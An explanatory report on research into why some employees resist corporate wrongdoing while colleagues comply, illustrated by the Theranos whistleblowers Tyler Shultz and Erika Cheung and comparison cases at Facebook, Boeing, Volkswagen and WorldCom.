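# Why some employees resisted corporate wrongdoing when most colleagues complied

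## What counts as resisting wrongdoing at work, and how many people do it?

Corporate wrongdoing is illegal or unethical conduct by a company or by people acting for it, such as accounting fraud, falsified safety tests, or selling products that don't do what the seller claims. Other employees, such as bookkeepers, engineers and lab technicians, usually come across signs of it in their ordinary work. Many carry on as before, some object, and a few persist in objecting, as Tyler Shultz and Erika Cheung did at the blood-testing company Theranos. Since the 1980s, psychologists and management researchers have studied how people who object differ from their colleagues. Possible explanations include personality, rank, how recently a person joined, and how much of their life depends on the employer. The answer matters wherever staff might receive an improper order, including at companies building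 the most advanced AI systems.

### From a private word to the newspapers

An employee who thinks something is wrong can object in private to the person responsible, refuse to take part, report it to a manager or an ethics office, resign in protest, or go to a regulator, a legislator or a journalist. Some do several of these, and may refuse first, report when the pressure continues, and resign when the report changes nothing. Anyone who does at least one counts as a resister, and a colleague who knew much the same facts and carried on counts as a complying peer. Resignations are hard to classify because an employee who leaves in protest and one who quietly finds another job can look the same from outside.

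Principled dissent is the broadest of the usual terms. It means any effort to protest or change a practice one finds morally objectionable, so it covers an argument in a meeting as well as a letter to a prosecutor. *The role of personality in whistleblowing* (Fischer, Thielmann and Gollwitzer, 2024) uses a narrower definition for moral courage, which is acting to stop or redress someone else's moral violation despite the risk of suffering for it. It treats whistleblowing as a special case of moral courage that happens inside organisations. *The power of moral concerns in predicting whistleblowing decisions* (Dungan, Young and Waytz, 2019) also requires the person to act for the sake of a moral principle. By that definition, an engineer who reports a real fraud purely to get back at her boss has blown the whistle without showing moral courage.

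Scholars disagree about what whistleblowing means. The most common definition in empirical research comes from Marcia Miceli and Janet Near, and *Whistleblowing in the Australian Public Sector* (Brown, 2008) also uses it. Miceli and Near define whistleblowing as the disclosure by current or former members of an organisation of illegal, immoral or illegitimate practices under their employer's control, to someone who may be able to act on it, including a supervisor. The definition doesn't depend on motive, since a self-serving disclosure can still expose something the public needs to know.

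Fischer and colleagues instead use a much stricter 1999 definition by Jubb. The disclosure must be voluntary, enter the public record, and go to an outside body that could put things right. This excludes internal reports and reports that a person's job requires, such as a safety problem that an employee has a duty to pass to a supervisor. Some academics are even stricter and recognise only disclosure to the general public. Brown rejects this view because information can enter the record confidentially and still reach the people who need it.

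Who counts as a whistleblower depends on the definition. An employee might spend a year fighting the chief executive over a fraud, lose her job for it and never call a regulator. She is a whistleblower under Miceli and Near's definition but not under Jubb's, although she resisted wrongdoing in either case.

### Four places to drop out

In 1985 Dozier and Miceli described whistleblowing as a six-step decision, building on Latané and Darley's work on why bystanders do or don't help in an emergency. The employee must notice the wrongdoing, judge that it deserves action, feel personally responsible for correcting it, know of at least one action that might work, choose the most suitable one, and conclude that the benefits outweigh the drawbacks. Fischer and colleagues condensed these steps into four phases: detecting and interpreting, assuming responsibility, choosing a response, and weighing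 benefits against drawbacks.

Suppose five people in the test lab at a bicycle helmet company see a spreadsheet showing that a batch of helmets failed its impact test but was shipped with a passing certificate.

- Pat assumes that somebody retested the batch, and never thinks of it as wrongdoing.
- Joan is sure it's wrong but takes it to be the quality manager's job to deal with.
- Ravi feels that he ought to do something. But the quality manager signed the certificate, and he can't think who else would listen.
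- Tomas knows that the safety regulator has a hotline. He also knows what six months without pay would do to his family.
- Ines rings the hotline.

The first four all kept quiet, so they look identical from outside, but they stopped at different phases, and different things would have led them to speak up. Savings might have been enough for Tomas but would have made no difference to Pat.

Pat's phase merges two of the original steps, because people make moral judgments so quickly and intuitively that researchers can't cleanly separate seeing a wrong from judging it to be one. People can easily disagree in good faith about what is wrong. Fischer and colleagues give the example of Edward Snowden, who disclosed the US National Security Agency's mass surveillance programmes. Even after his disclosures, 40% of Americans in a representative poll thought it acceptable for the government to monitor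 US citizens' communications. Some of Snowden's colleagues may have stayed silent because they saw nothing to report.

Psychologists call Joan's reasoning diffusion of responsibility: the more people know about a problem, the less each feels obliged to deal with it. The effect is well established for emergencies but less certain in the workplace. Fischer and colleagues expect it to apply there too, but acknowledge that Miceli and others found the opposite in 1991, when the presence of more bystanders made whistleblowing more likely.

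In the third phase, the employee compares the available responses and weighs loyalty to colleagues. Reporting to a regulator may protect strangers at the expense of those colleagues, so an employee who finds a practice dubious but not outrageous may think an outside report excessive. Others, like Ravi, get no further because none of the responses seems likely to work. Near and colleagues (2004), in *Does Type of Wrongdoing Affect the Whistle-Blowing Process?*, surveyed employees of a large US military base. Those who had observed wrongdoing but not reported it most often said they thought nothing could be done to rectify the situation.

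The consequences Tomas has in mind are real. Whistleblowers can face dismissal, blocked careers, ostracism, bullying and lost sleep. Staying silent also hurts people, mostly through guilt and self-blame, but Fischer and colleagues judge that speaking up typically harms the individual more. Believing that nothing will change also affects the decision in this phase, because it leaves almost no expected benefit to weigh against the harm. An observer who ticks "nothing could be done" on a questionnaire may have run out of options, or may have had one and decided that it wasn't worth the pain.

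The phases can occur out of order, and people can repeat them. An employee might weigh the risks first and only then look for firmer proof. After failing to think of anyone to tell, Ravi might decide that the certificate was never his responsibility, which would ease his discomfort. If an interviewer asked him a year later why he did nothing, he might well give Joan's answer. This is a reason to be somewhat cautious about the explanations that silent colleagues give afterwards.

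### How many report

At the military base, 26% of the employees who had observed wrongdoing reported it, according to Fischer and colleagues. Brown's team surveyed 7,663 officials in 118 Australian public sector agencies. Of the 5,473 who had direct evidence of some wrongdoing in the previous two years, 2,146 (39%) had formally reported the instance they thought most serious.

The third large survey comes from the US Merit Systems Protection Board, which protects the federal civil service against improper personnel practices. In 2010 it asked federal employees whether they had personally observed, or obtained direct evidence of, illegal or wasteful activity involving their agency in the past year. Dungan and colleagues count 3,770 observers among the 42,020 respondents. Of these observers, 1,764 (47%) had told somebody with the authority to act, 1,312 had reported to no one, 601 had told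 only relatives, friends, co-workers or an unspecified "other", and 93 didn't answer the question.

Reporting rates vary more widely in other surveys. In an earlier round of the federal survey, in 1983, only 31% of employees who knew of misconduct had reported it, according to the GAO, the congressional watchdog. Rates are often higher among staff at private companies. The Ethics & Compliance Initiative's *ECI Announces Publication of the Global Business Ethics Survey U.S. Trends Report* (2025) puts the rate among US company employees at 64% in 2023, down from 75% in 2017. Ethisphere's *2025 E&C Program Trends & Employee Perceptions* (2025), however, reports that half of employees worldwide stay silent about misconduct they witness.

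These numbers depend partly on what each survey counted as wrongdoing, so they don't rank the groups by courage. The Australian questionnaire listed 38 kinds of wrongdoing, including private use of office equipment and sloppy record keeping, and 71% of respondents had seen at least one of them. The federal question was about illegal or wasteful activity, and roughly one in ten respondents said yes. A survey that counts minor irregularities will include many that hardly anyone would bother to report. The Australian data support this, since observers were more likely to report wrongdoing they considered more serious.

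The definition of a report changes the measured rate even more. In the 2010 federal data, 63% of observers told at least one other person, 47% told someone who could act, and 10% (359 people) told someone outside their agency's own channels. Even the last group includes people who went to a union representative, the most common outside recipient. The U.S. Merit Systems Protection Board's *Blowing The Whistle* (2011) reports that 7.2% of observers told a union representative and 0.6% told the news media.

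The Australian count shrinks in the same way. Of the 2,146 people who reported, Brown's team judged that 1,497 had done so outside the normal duties of their job, which lowers the rate from 39% of observers to 27%. Excluding reports that concerned only personnel or workplace grievances, such as bullying or unfair dismissal, leaves 913 public-interest whistleblowers, about 17% of observers. That percentage is a little low because the observers still include some people who had seen only a workplace grievance. Only 9.7% of the public-interest whistleblowers involved an outside body at any stage, which is roughly 90 people, or under 2% of all observers. Fewer than 1% of the whistleblowers went to the media.

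Raising a concern with the boss is fairly common, but taking it outside the organisation is rare. External reports usually follow internal ones. Of the 359 federal employees who went outside, 272 had also reported internally, and 97% of the Australian whistleblowers began inside. Whether someone goes outside therefore depends partly on how the organisation responded to the internal report. An employee whose manager fixes the problem has no reason to call a regulator, however brave she is. A definition that counts only outside disclosure therefore classifies employees partly by their managers' behaviour, which is a good reason to use the wider definition when the aim is to learn about the employees themselves.

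These surveys hardly capture two forms of resistance, resigning in protest and quietly refusing to take part. The federal and Australian researchers sampled current staff, which excluded anyone who had resigned. They also asked about reporting, so an accountant who refused to sign a false statement and told nobody would have been counted as an observer who did nothing. The typical case also differs from a corporate scandal, since waste made up 60% of the wrongdoing that federal observers described. Findings about who tells a supervisor about a badly managed programme may or may not apply to who defies a chief executive.

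### Resisters beside colleagues who saw the same thing

Books and newspaper profiles of whistleblowers tend to describe the whistleblower closely and the silent colleagues barely at all, so they can't show what sets the whistleblower apart. If eight out of ten whistleblowers are stubborn, religious, or married to someone with a good salary, the same may be true of eight out of ten colleagues who kept quiet. To find out what distinguishes resisters, researchers have to compare them with people who saw the same wrongdoing and went along with it.

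A biased sample can make whistleblowers' suffering look far more common than it is. In the mid-1990s the Australian researcher de Maria surveyed 83 whistleblowers in Queensland whom he had found through a newspaper advertisement and word of mouth. All of them had suffered in some way, and he concluded that suffering was part of the definition of a whistleblower. Brown objects that this method attracts people with grievances. When his own team surveyed staff across whole agencies, 22% of public-interest whistleblowers said that managers or co-workers had treated them badly for it. The two studies measured harm differently, and Brown's missed people who had left, but he doubts that including them would have raised the figure above 30%.

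Resisters are best compared with employees who saw wrongdoing and did not report it, since nobody knows what employees who never saw any would have done. Dungan and colleagues compared the 1,764 federal employees who reported wrongdoing with the 1,312 who saw it and reported it to no one, leaving the 34,463 who had seen none out of their main analysis. Inaction also varies widely between workplaces. In some Australian agencies fewer than 10% of staff who saw serious wrongdoing failed to act on it, while in others more than half did, so a resister from one agency and a silent observer from another may differ mainly in where they work.

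Even a careful survey has two problems. Each observer saw a different incident, so reporters and non-reporters may differ because one group saw something worse. Surveys also misclassify people like Pat. He would say he had not observed wrongdoing, so researchers would count him with colleagues who had never seen the spreadsheet. Comparing people inside a single company addresses both problems, because everyone faced the same wrongdoing and researchers can still study the people who explained it away. But a single company has very few resisters, often one or two, so almost any difference between them and their colleagues could be chance.

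## What set Tyler Shultz and Erika Cheung apart from their colleagues at Theranos?

Theranos suits such a comparison because several of its scientists and laboratory directors later testified under oath. Elizabeth Holmes founded the company in 2003 and told investors that its own machine could run any blood test from a finger prick. Ramesh "Sunny" Balwani, her romantic partner, was president and chief operating officer. In September 2013 Theranos began testing patients at Walgreens pharmacies. According to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Brief for the United States as Appellee* (2023), the company had not yet validated any test for patient use on any version of the machine. The version it used on patients, the Edison, never ran more than 12 kinds of test, and Theranos ran the rest on other manufacturers' analysers without telling investors. The brief is the prosecution's side of an appeal,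 but it cites sworn testimony. The appeal judges gave much the same account in the Ninth Circuit's *Order and Amended Opinion* (2025), which upheld the fraud convictions of Holmes and Balwani.

### Two recent graduates

Tyler Shultz met Holmes in 2011 at the home of his grandfather George Shultz, a former US secretary of state who sat on the Theranos board. He interned at the company and joined full time in 2013, after graduating from Stanford. *Inside a Whistleblower's Ordeal* (Smith, 2025) gives Shultz's own account of what followed. He arrived around the time of the Walgreens launch, and within days the company moved him to the team that validated tests, checking that they gave correct results before patients relied on them. Inside the Edison he found a pipette on a robotic arm. The pipette tips sometimes fell off during a run and jammed the gears.

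Shultz was already uneasy, and problems with a syphilis test alarmed him. When members of his team tried the test on themselves, more than 20% got a false positive. In BioSpace's *Theranos' Epic Self-Destruction Offers Lessons for Biotech Companies*, Shultz recalls that the machine classified 65% of known samples correctly in one run and 80% in another, while the validation report claimed 95%. He asked Daniel Young, a vice president, about the discrepancy. By Shultz's account, Young explained that the company left a range of results out of the calculation and widened that range until the figure reached 95%.

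Shultz took his concerns to colleagues, managers, Young, Holmes and his grandfather. He knew that others who complained had lost their jobs, but he was on friendly terms with Holmes and thought "she can't possibly do that to me". When he emailed Holmes about the science in early 2014, Balwani replied, calling him ignorant and arrogant and saying that anyone with a different surname would already have faced the most severe consequences. Shultz responded by giving notice, about eight months after starting full time. His parents had advised him to quit quietly and get on with his life.

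Erika Cheung was 22 and had just graduated from Berkeley when she joined Theranos in October 2013. She ran samples on the Edison machine every day. Before testing patients' blood, she had to run a quality control, checking that the machine's result for a sample of known value fell within an accepted range. In November the vitamin D controls failed, which under the lab's rules should have stopped her from testing patients. She reported the failures. Balwani called the performance "beyond unacceptable" in an email, and Holmes asked how fast they could resolve it. Fox Business' *Elizabeth Holmes trial* reports Cheung's testimony that another employee then left out some of the data so that the machine appeared to pass, and that the lab ran a patient's sample on it anyway.

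Cheung testified that this happened often. Staff deleted up to two of the six data points in a control, and nobody had defined what counted as an outlier. O'Brien, in *Former Theranos lab worker details concerns*, also reports the defence's answer that Theranos had disclosed the missing points in its calibration tables. Even with the deletions, about a quarter of controls on Theranos's own devices failed in March 2014, according to company data. Cheung said that machines approved by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) rarely failed.

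Cheung distrusted her own judgment at first. Whistleblower Network News' *HBO documentary features Theranos whistleblowers* (2019) describes a Stanford event where she remembered thinking "maybe there is something I'm not seeing", since the talented people around her seemed untroubled. Shultz told the same audience that he never doubted he was right. Cheung became more certain by keeping detailed records, including whether each control had passed and whether the people running it had the right training. She and Shultz had also become close friends, and they compared notes.

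Cheung raised her concerns with colleagues and managers, then with Balwani. He asked what qualified her to raise them and whether she wanted to work there at all. In The Irish Times' *Theranos*, Cheung recalls him telling her to do the job he was paying her for, "which is to test samples". She never approached Holmes, because Shultz knew Holmes better and had already written to her. Cheung and Shultz went together to see his grandfather, who was polite but didn't believe them. Cheung resigned in April 2014, after six months.

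### Regulators, a reporter and private investigators

Up to this point both had complained inside the organisation, as most people who reported wrongdoing in the federal and Australian surveys did. Shultz was the first to go to a regulator, according to NPR's *Theranos whistleblower celebrated Elizabeth Holmes verdict by 'popping champagne'*. Laboratories must pass periodic proficiency tests, and he had found that Theranos was running its own on commercial equipment instead of the Edison. He wrote to New York state regulators under an alias.

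By spring 2015 John Carreyrou of the *Wall Street Journal* was investigating Theranos. He contacted Cheung, who talked to him as "a final resort", and Shultz, who used a prepaid phone bought with cash. Around the same time Cheung, with a lawyer's help, wrote to the Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that oversees blood-testing laboratories. Despite the precautions, by May 2015 Balwani had texted Holmes the first names of three suspected sources, "Tyler", "Erika" and "Adam", and she replied that she knew.

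Theranos then put pressure on Tyler Shultz through his family. When Tyler admitted talking to a reporter, his father was angrier than Tyler had ever seen him and listed reasons to be frightened, including the company's money and its readiness to sue. Theranos lawyers were waiting out of sight at his grandfather's house. They had told his grandfather, George Shultz, that they wanted Tyler to sign a confidentiality agreement, but the document they gave Tyler retracted his claims, and they threatened a ruinous lawsuit if he refused to sign. The argument grew so heated that George asked the lawyers to leave. Tyler never signed, and his legal bills came to nearly half a million dollars. His parents said they would sell their home to pay the bills, but begged him not to make them do it.

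Cheung had expected Theranos to sue her for talking to Carreyrou. A man who seemed to have been following her came to her new workplace and delivered a threatening letter in which the company's lawyers accused her of revealing trade secrets. Theranos had also found out where she was living, although she had told nobody the address, not even her parents. According to a court document cited by O'Brien, the company spent more than $150,000 on a private investigator to watch Cheung and Shultz. Cheung moved to Hong Kong in 2016. Holmes admitted at trial that she had been "aggressive" in trying to silence the sources, and said she regretted it.

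CMS and FDA inspectors arrived unannounced in August and September 2015, and the *Journal* published Carreyrou's article on 15 October. CMS reported in January 2016 that the lab's deficiencies put patients in "immediate jeopardy". Holmes conceded in court that this report vindicated the quality-control concerns Cheung and Shultz had raised with her two years earlier. A jury convicted her in 2022 of defrauding investors but acquitted her on the charges about patients, although harm to patients was what had worried Cheung most. A second jury convicted Balwani on every count. George Shultz never apologised to his grandson Tyler, but he did tell him that he had done the right thing.

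### Colleagues who saw the same failures

Surekha Gangakhedkar, a long-serving Theranos scientist, objected before Shultz and Cheung did. She had seen problems recur in several versions of the machine. In August 2013, she returned from holiday and learned that the company was about to use it on patients. She told Holmes that it wasn't ready, and Holmes replied that she had made a promise to Walgreens and didn't have much choice. Gangakhedkar resigned in September and took printed documents with her, in breach of her confidentiality agreement. KTVZ's *Elizabeth Holmes moved ahead with Walgreens rollout despite internal concerns* quotes her reason: "I was also worried that I would be blamed."

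Gangakhedkar's departure looked quite different in the company's files. In *Resignation* (Ramamurthy and Noyes, 2013), an email chain that became a trial exhibit, another long-serving employee, Tina Noyes, gives notice effective the same day and thanks her colleagues for their integrity. Mona Ramamurthy, who was handling the paperwork, then tells Holmes and Balwani that Gangakhedkar believed Noyes was leaving because of health, family life and stress, and had said her own reason was similar. The email doesn't mention the machine. Someone afraid of blame has good reason to give the personnel office a bland explanation, and stress may have been part of the truth. But anyone working from the personnel records alone would count two people who left for personal reasons, while the prosecution, drawing on Gangakhedkar's testimony, says that several scientists felt compelled to resign over the launch.

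Stories about such departures also changed as employees repeated them. Shultz says he heard on his first day that the company had more or less fired a manager responsible for validation on the spot after she warned Holmes. He probably means Gangakhedkar, who had actually resigned.

Adam Rosendorff, the "Adam" in Balwani's text, had much more standing than either graduate. He was a physician who had overseen laboratory testing at a children's hospital for five years, and he directed the Theranos clinical lab from April 2013. He told Holmes before the launch that the company's own tests weren't ready. She went ahead, and he stayed for another fourteen months, raising concerns with her and Balwani while the lab kept reporting results from the Edison. The trade publication Dark Daily reports that he asked Balwani to take his name off the lab's federal licence so he would not be legally responsible.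 In October 2014 complaints from doctors "reached a crescendo", and he resigned in November. Fortune (2021) reported that he told the jury he had felt it was "a question on my integrity as a physician" not to remain.

Holmes's lawyers cross-examined Rosendorff for four days, longer than any other witness. They argued that federal rules made him, as laboratory director, responsible for the accuracy of results, and that he was already preparing to leave while he interviewed for his next job. He did start at another company in January 2015. The defence wanted to shift blame from Holmes, but its point about responsibility also matters for judging Rosendorff as a resister. He objected for more than a year but kept working at Theranos. An observer in the summer of 2014 might reasonably have counted him among the employees who complied.

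After leaving Theranos, the lab director kept evidence and was thinking about how to make the problems public when Carreyrou called. He testified that he "felt obligated to alert the public" but hadn't quite known how, according to Bloomberg's *Theranos Lab Director Reveals Himself to Be Source in WSJ Expose* (2021). Carreyrou calls the director his "first and most important source" and describes Shultz and Cheung as corroborating sources, though he says he couldn't have broken the story without all three.

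Mark Pandori, formerly chief microbiologist at San Francisco's public health laboratory, served as a laboratory director alongside Rosendorff from December 2013 until he left in May 2014. He saw the same proficiency-testing problem as Shultz. When the lab ran identical tests on Theranos and commercial machines, differences in the results led him to question the Edison's accuracy. The Ninth Circuit's opinion says that Theranos employees took their concerns to Holmes and Balwani at the time, but it doesn't specify what Pandori told them. He became publicly known as a critic only when he testified.

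The next lab directors were legally responsible for the test results, but they saw so little of the lab that they could hardly have objected. This makes them poor comparisons for Cheung. After Rosendorff left, Holmes and Balwani appointed Balwani's dermatologist, Sunil Dhawan, who visited the lab twice and worked about ten hours in all. They also appointed a co-director, Lynette Sawyer, who never entered the lab, according to Dark Daily. In *Director services ending June 30, 2015* (Sawyer, 2015), she tells Balwani that she is finishing her last batch of documents and expresses no concern.

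Kingshuk Das, whom Holmes hired as laboratory director in December 2015, found that the Edison had reported a prostate result for female patients that it should only have detected in men. He told Holmes that the machines had apparently not worked from the beginning, rejected her explanation that poor laboratory practice was to blame, and declared the Edison unsuitable for clinical use. In March 2016 Theranos voided all 50,000 to 60,000 results that the Edison had produced in 2014 and 2015. Contradicting Holmes took some independence, since Das reported directly to her. But he did so after the *Journal* article and with a damning federal report in hand, and evidence at trial showed that Holmes, the lawyers and the outside consultants all agreed to void the tests. Cheung had told Balwani much the same thing about the machines when no regulator was asking about them.

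Least is known about the colleagues who would make the best comparison, the technicians who ran the same controls as Cheung. Some of them deleted data points. Cheung remembers them as nonchalant, "just going through the motions", and Shultz remembers jokes. Cheung thinks they complied because there were few jobs for scientists at start-ups and everyone wanted to be part of the next great success. But she was describing her peers years later, as someone who had resisted. Some of their apparent nonchalance may have hidden doubts like hers, since she too spent weeks running samples while wondering whether she was wrong.

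| Person | Rank | Time at Theranos | Outside ties | Access to the evidence | Final act |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erika Cheung | Lab associate | Oct 2013 – Apr 2014 | New graduate; no powerful connections known | Ran quality controls daily | Resigned; spoke to the *Journal* and CMS in 2015 |
| Tyler Shultz | Junior employee, validation team | About eight months from 2013 | Grandfather on the board; parents able to back him | Validation data and reports | Resigned; reported to New York regulators and the *Journal* |
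| Surekha Gangakhedkar | Senior scientist | Long-serving; left Sept 2013 | Little known | Several versions of the machine | Resigned before launch; testified |
| Adam Rosendorff | Laboratory director | Apr 2013 – Nov 2014 | Physician; new job by Jan 2015 | All clinical results and doctors' complaints | Resigned; spoke to the *Journal* |
| Mark Pandori | Laboratory director | Dec 2013 – May 2014 | Established public health scientist | Controls and proficiency comparisons | Left; testified |
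| Sunil Dhawan | Laboratory director | From late 2014 | Dermatologist; Balwani was his patient | Two visits | No objection known |
| Kingshuk Das | Laboratory director | Hired Dec 2015; laid off 2018 | Former laboratory director at UCLA | Full retrospective data | Told Holmes the machines had failed; voided the results |
| Other lab technicians | Junior | Varied; high turnover | Unknown | Many ran the same controls | Mostly unknown |

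### Which explanations fit

Objecting was fairly common at Theranos. *A Conversation with Theranos Whistleblower Tyler Shultz*, by Skeet, an ethicist who interviewed Shultz in 2018, reports that many employees spoke up and that the company overlooked them, shut them down or dismissed them. Even Holmes's brother escalated concerns. Shultz describes a feedback loop in which management punished those who spoke up, so that the company ended up with people "willing to just do what they are told". If he's right, the technicians still there in 2015 were partly those left after earlier objectors had gone, and comparing them with Cheung would make the original staff seem more passive than they were. The question is why a few former employees kept pressing their concerns after Theranos had rebuffed them and they had left.

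Shultz and Cheung were both new and junior. Most people notice this, and it may matter, since neither had spent years building the machine. Whether newcomers generally speak up more is a question for the survey evidence, but at Theranos, newness can't explain much by itself. High turnover meant that many of the technicians who stayed silent were probably new too, and Gangakhedkar had been there for years when she confronted Holmes. Low rank doesn't set the two apart either, since their peers in the lab were also junior and the director above them also became a source.

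Rank did change the reply each person got. Balwani told Cheung she was hardly out of college, and at trial the defence made her list her superiors' medical degrees and doctorates. Rosendorff had the credentials Cheung lacked but got no further with Holmes. He also had more to fear from disclosure because the results had gone out under his licence, whereas a technician with a bachelor's degree could report the lab without admitting responsibility for running it.

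Only Shultz had powerful relatives, and they both helped and hindered him. His surname gave him access to Holmes and a board member, and it probably delayed his punishment, as Balwani more or less admitted in an email. His parents' willingness to sell their house let him hold out against a company that could outspend almost anyone. But they had also advised him to leave quietly, and his grandfather, George Shultz, trusted Holmes over him. George told him that Theranos machines were flying on medical helicopters in Afghanistan, which was untrue. Shultz now wishes he had gone straight to the Securities and Exchange Commission, and Skeet reports that he thinks he didn't partly because of his relationship with his grandfather. He wanted to rescue his grandfather's reputation, so he focused on trying to persuade him.

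Cheung went to both the press and a federal regulator as a former employee, without the money and protection of a family like Shultz's. She still had some help from his family connections, however, because she left dealing with Holmes to Shultz and met a board member only because he was Shultz's grandfather. Shultz has told students that people in their early twenties are free to take such risks and should use that freedom. Having few ties to hold them back could plausibly explain why both of them acted, but it would apply equally to any other new graduate in the lab.

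Their friendship is harder to dismiss as an explanation. Theranos kept its departments apart, and when Cheung began sending reports to Shultz's team, Balwani forbade staff to discuss work outside their own department. Cheung knew that the controls were failing on machines in daily use, and Shultz knew how the company had approved the tests. Together they could rule out the possibility that another department was dealing with the problem, which a technician who knew only about the failed controls could still believe. Each also had an ally who thought the same, and researchers have directly tested the effect of such an ally in experiments on conformity and obedience. But an ally wasn't essential, since Rosendorff had no comparable partner among the known sources.

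Access to the evidence seems closer to a requirement for speaking out. All three known press sources had seen the failures in the data themselves. Daniel Edlin, who worked on the military projects and had no scientific background, testified that the *Journal* article was pivotal in his understanding of what the machine could do. But access wasn't enough, since the technicians who deleted the data points had it too.

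The remaining explanation is character, which is the one Cheung and Shultz tend to give. "I'm not one of those people who can keep quiet," Cheung said in 2019. Shultz said he would advise his younger self not to do it, and that his younger self would ignore him. Both said this after the public had come to see them as heroes, and nobody measured their personalities, or their colleagues', in 2013. Confidence in their own judgment seems the most relevant trait, but they didn't share it. Shultz was certain from early on, and now concedes that Balwani had a point about his arrogance, while Cheung needed months of records to be sure.

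Luck also played a part. Cheung, Shultz and Rosendorff all say that Carreyrou approached them, and by then all three had left Theranos, so they no longer had jobs there to lose. Rosendorff had wanted to tell the public for months but hadn't worked out how. Without Carreyrou's phone call, he might have done no more than resign unhappily and take another job, which is roughly how Pandori would have looked from outside. Shultz's anonymous letter to New York and Cheung's letter to CMS are better evidence of unusual persistence, because they had to find the regulators and write to them on their own initiative. But the Irish Times notes that some of the Theranos whistleblowers have stayed anonymous, and they may include one or more of the technicians who seemed so nonchalant to Cheung.

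## Do resisters at other companies resemble the two from Theranos?

Six resisters from Facebook, Boeing, Volkswagen and the telecommunications company WorldCom help test whether the traits Shultz and Cheung shared were more than coincidence. These cases can show that a trait isn't necessary for resistance, since one long-serving executive who resisted is enough to disprove the idea that only newcomers do. But because the six were deliberately chosen to be varied, the number who were senior or new doesn't indicate how common such people are among resisters.

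### Six resisters at four companies

Sophie Zhang most resembles Erika Cheung. She joined Facebook in January 2018 as a data scientist on a team that fought fake activity, mostly spam, and in her spare time she looked for fake accounts in politics. In her testimony to the UK Parliament, she describes finding thousands of fake accounts that favoured the president of Honduras (Joint Committee on the Draft Online Safety Bill, *Corrected oral evidence*, 2021). She escalated the problem as far as a vice-president, but Facebook took eleven and a half months to remove the network. Around the end of 2019, the company told her to stop this work or lose her job. It later fired her, and BuzzFeed News reported on her internal exit memo in September 2020 (Popovich, *Facebook Whistleblower Sophie Zhang Testifies Before Parliament*, 2021).

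Frances Haugen had been a product manager at large technology companies since 2006. She told the US Senate that she joined Facebook in 2019 because online material had radicalised someone close to her (*Statement of Frances Haugen*, 2021). She worked on political misinformation and then on counter-espionage. A week after Zhang testified, Haugen told the same Joint Committee on the Draft Online Safety Bill that she had repeatedly warned that critical teams were understaffed. She said she lost faith in her chain of command when Facebook dissolved its civic integrity team. She resigned in April 2021 and left in May with thousands of pages of internal documents, according to *Whistleblower to Senate*. The documents included Facebook's own research on harm to users, so other employees had found much of the evidence before she did.

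Ed Pierson, a retired naval captain, had worked for Boeing since 2008 and was a senior manager at the factory in Renton, Washington, that built the 737. His testimony to Congress, *Statement of Edward F. Pierson* (2019), describes tired staff working out of sequence while quality problems rose by more than 30%. In June 2018 he bypassed several managers and emailed the head of the 737 programme to recommend stopping the production line. He retired voluntarily in August, after sharing the exchange with colleagues in the hope that they would follow it up. Two new 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. Pierson wrote to the chief executive and the board after the first crash and to regulators after the second. He suspects that conditions at the factory contributed, but US accident investigators told him that his concerns fell outside their role in the inquiries.

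Curtis Ewbank, an engineer who joined Boeing in 2010, studied past crashes and designed cockpit alerts. Around 2014 his group proposed equipping the 737 MAX with synthetic airspeed, which calculates a plane's speed from a separate set of sensors. It could have detected the false sensor readings that set off both MAX crashes. *Boeing whistleblower* (Gates, Miletich and Kamb, 2019) reports that managers rejected the proposal three times over cost and pilot training. Ewbank left in 2015, returned in late 2018 to work on a different aircraft, and filed an internal ethics complaint seven weeks after the second crash. In June 2020 he wrote to a Senate committee (Gates, *Boeing whistleblower alleges systemic problems with 737 Max*).

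At Volkswagen, the first known objections came in 2006, almost a decade before the scandal. The company had developed diesel cars with a "defeat device", software that recognised an emissions test and cut pollution only while the test lasted. When Volkswagen pleaded guilty in 2017, it admitted in an agreed statement of facts that lower-level engineers had objected to the software. A more senior manager told them to carry on and not get caught.

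Stuart Johnson went along with Volkswagen's story before he told regulators the truth in 2015. According to Ewing's *Inside VW's campaign of trickery*, Johnson was second in command to the executive Oliver Schmidt in October 2014, and was on a conference call when Volkswagen offered US regulators a recall instead of an honest explanation. Johnson then replaced Schmidt as head of US emissions compliance, according to a news report reposted on Dailymotion. In August 2015, against his supervisors' instructions, he told Alberto Ayala of the California Air Resources Board (CARB) about the software. Ayala later confirmed this, according to The Truth About Cars' *Volkswagen's Diesel Whistleblower Identified in New Book* (2017).

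Cynthia Cooper, the most senior of the six, was vice-president of internal audit at WorldCom, which made more than $9 billion of false or unsupported accounting entries between 1999 and 2002. Beresford, Katzenbach and Rogers (2003) reconstructed the fraud for the company's board in *Report of Investigation*. Cooper reported largely to Scott Sullivan, the chief financial officer, who was directing the fraud. In May 2002 her team began auditing capital spending and heard of "prepaid capacity", a label for running costs that accountants had booked as assets to inflate profits. Sullivan asked her to delay the audit. She refused and took the matter to a board member and the outside auditor. On 17 June the controller, David Myers, admitted to her that he had nothing to support the entries, and WorldCom announced the problem eight days later.

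| Person | Rank | Time at the company | Outside resources | First known internal step | Final act |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sophie Zhang | Data scientist | Jan 2018 – 2020 | Little known | Raised fake networks with colleagues and managers | Exit memo; testified to Parliament |
| Frances Haugen | Product manager, no direct reports | 2019 – May 2021 | Experience at three other large technology companies | Warned of understaffing | Took documents; testified to the Senate and Parliament |
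| Curtis Ewbank | Engineer | 2010–2015; from Nov 2018 | Had worked in the space industry and already left Boeing once | Backed a safety proposal | Ethics complaint; letter to the Senate |
| Ed Pierson | Senior manager | 2008 – Aug 2018 | Completed 30-year naval career | Emailed the head of the 737 programme | Went to regulators; testified to Congress |
| Stuart Johnson | Head of US emissions compliance | In the US compliance office by Oct 2014 | Little known | None known | Told CARB about the software |
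| Cynthia Cooper | Vice-president of internal audit | In that post by 1999 | Little known | Pressed on with an audit | Took the findings to the board's audit committee |

### What they shared with Shultz and Cheung

The two from Theranos were young and new to the company, but not all of the resisters elsewhere were. Haugen and Zhang had each been at Facebook for about two years or less when they began objecting, but Pierson had spent a decade at Boeing and Cooper had run her department for at least three years. Three of the six held senior posts, though these cases don't show whether senior staff object more often than junior ones.

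Like the two from Theranos, most of the other resisters had jobs that involved checking things. Tyler Shultz validated tests and Cheung ran quality controls. Cooper audited accounts, Johnson handled emissions compliance, and Ewbank reviewed flight controls and past accidents. Zhang's team was responsible for finding fake accounts, though nobody expected her to look for political ones. Pierson wasn't a quality inspector, but his work supporting production let him see the factory's delays and defects every day.

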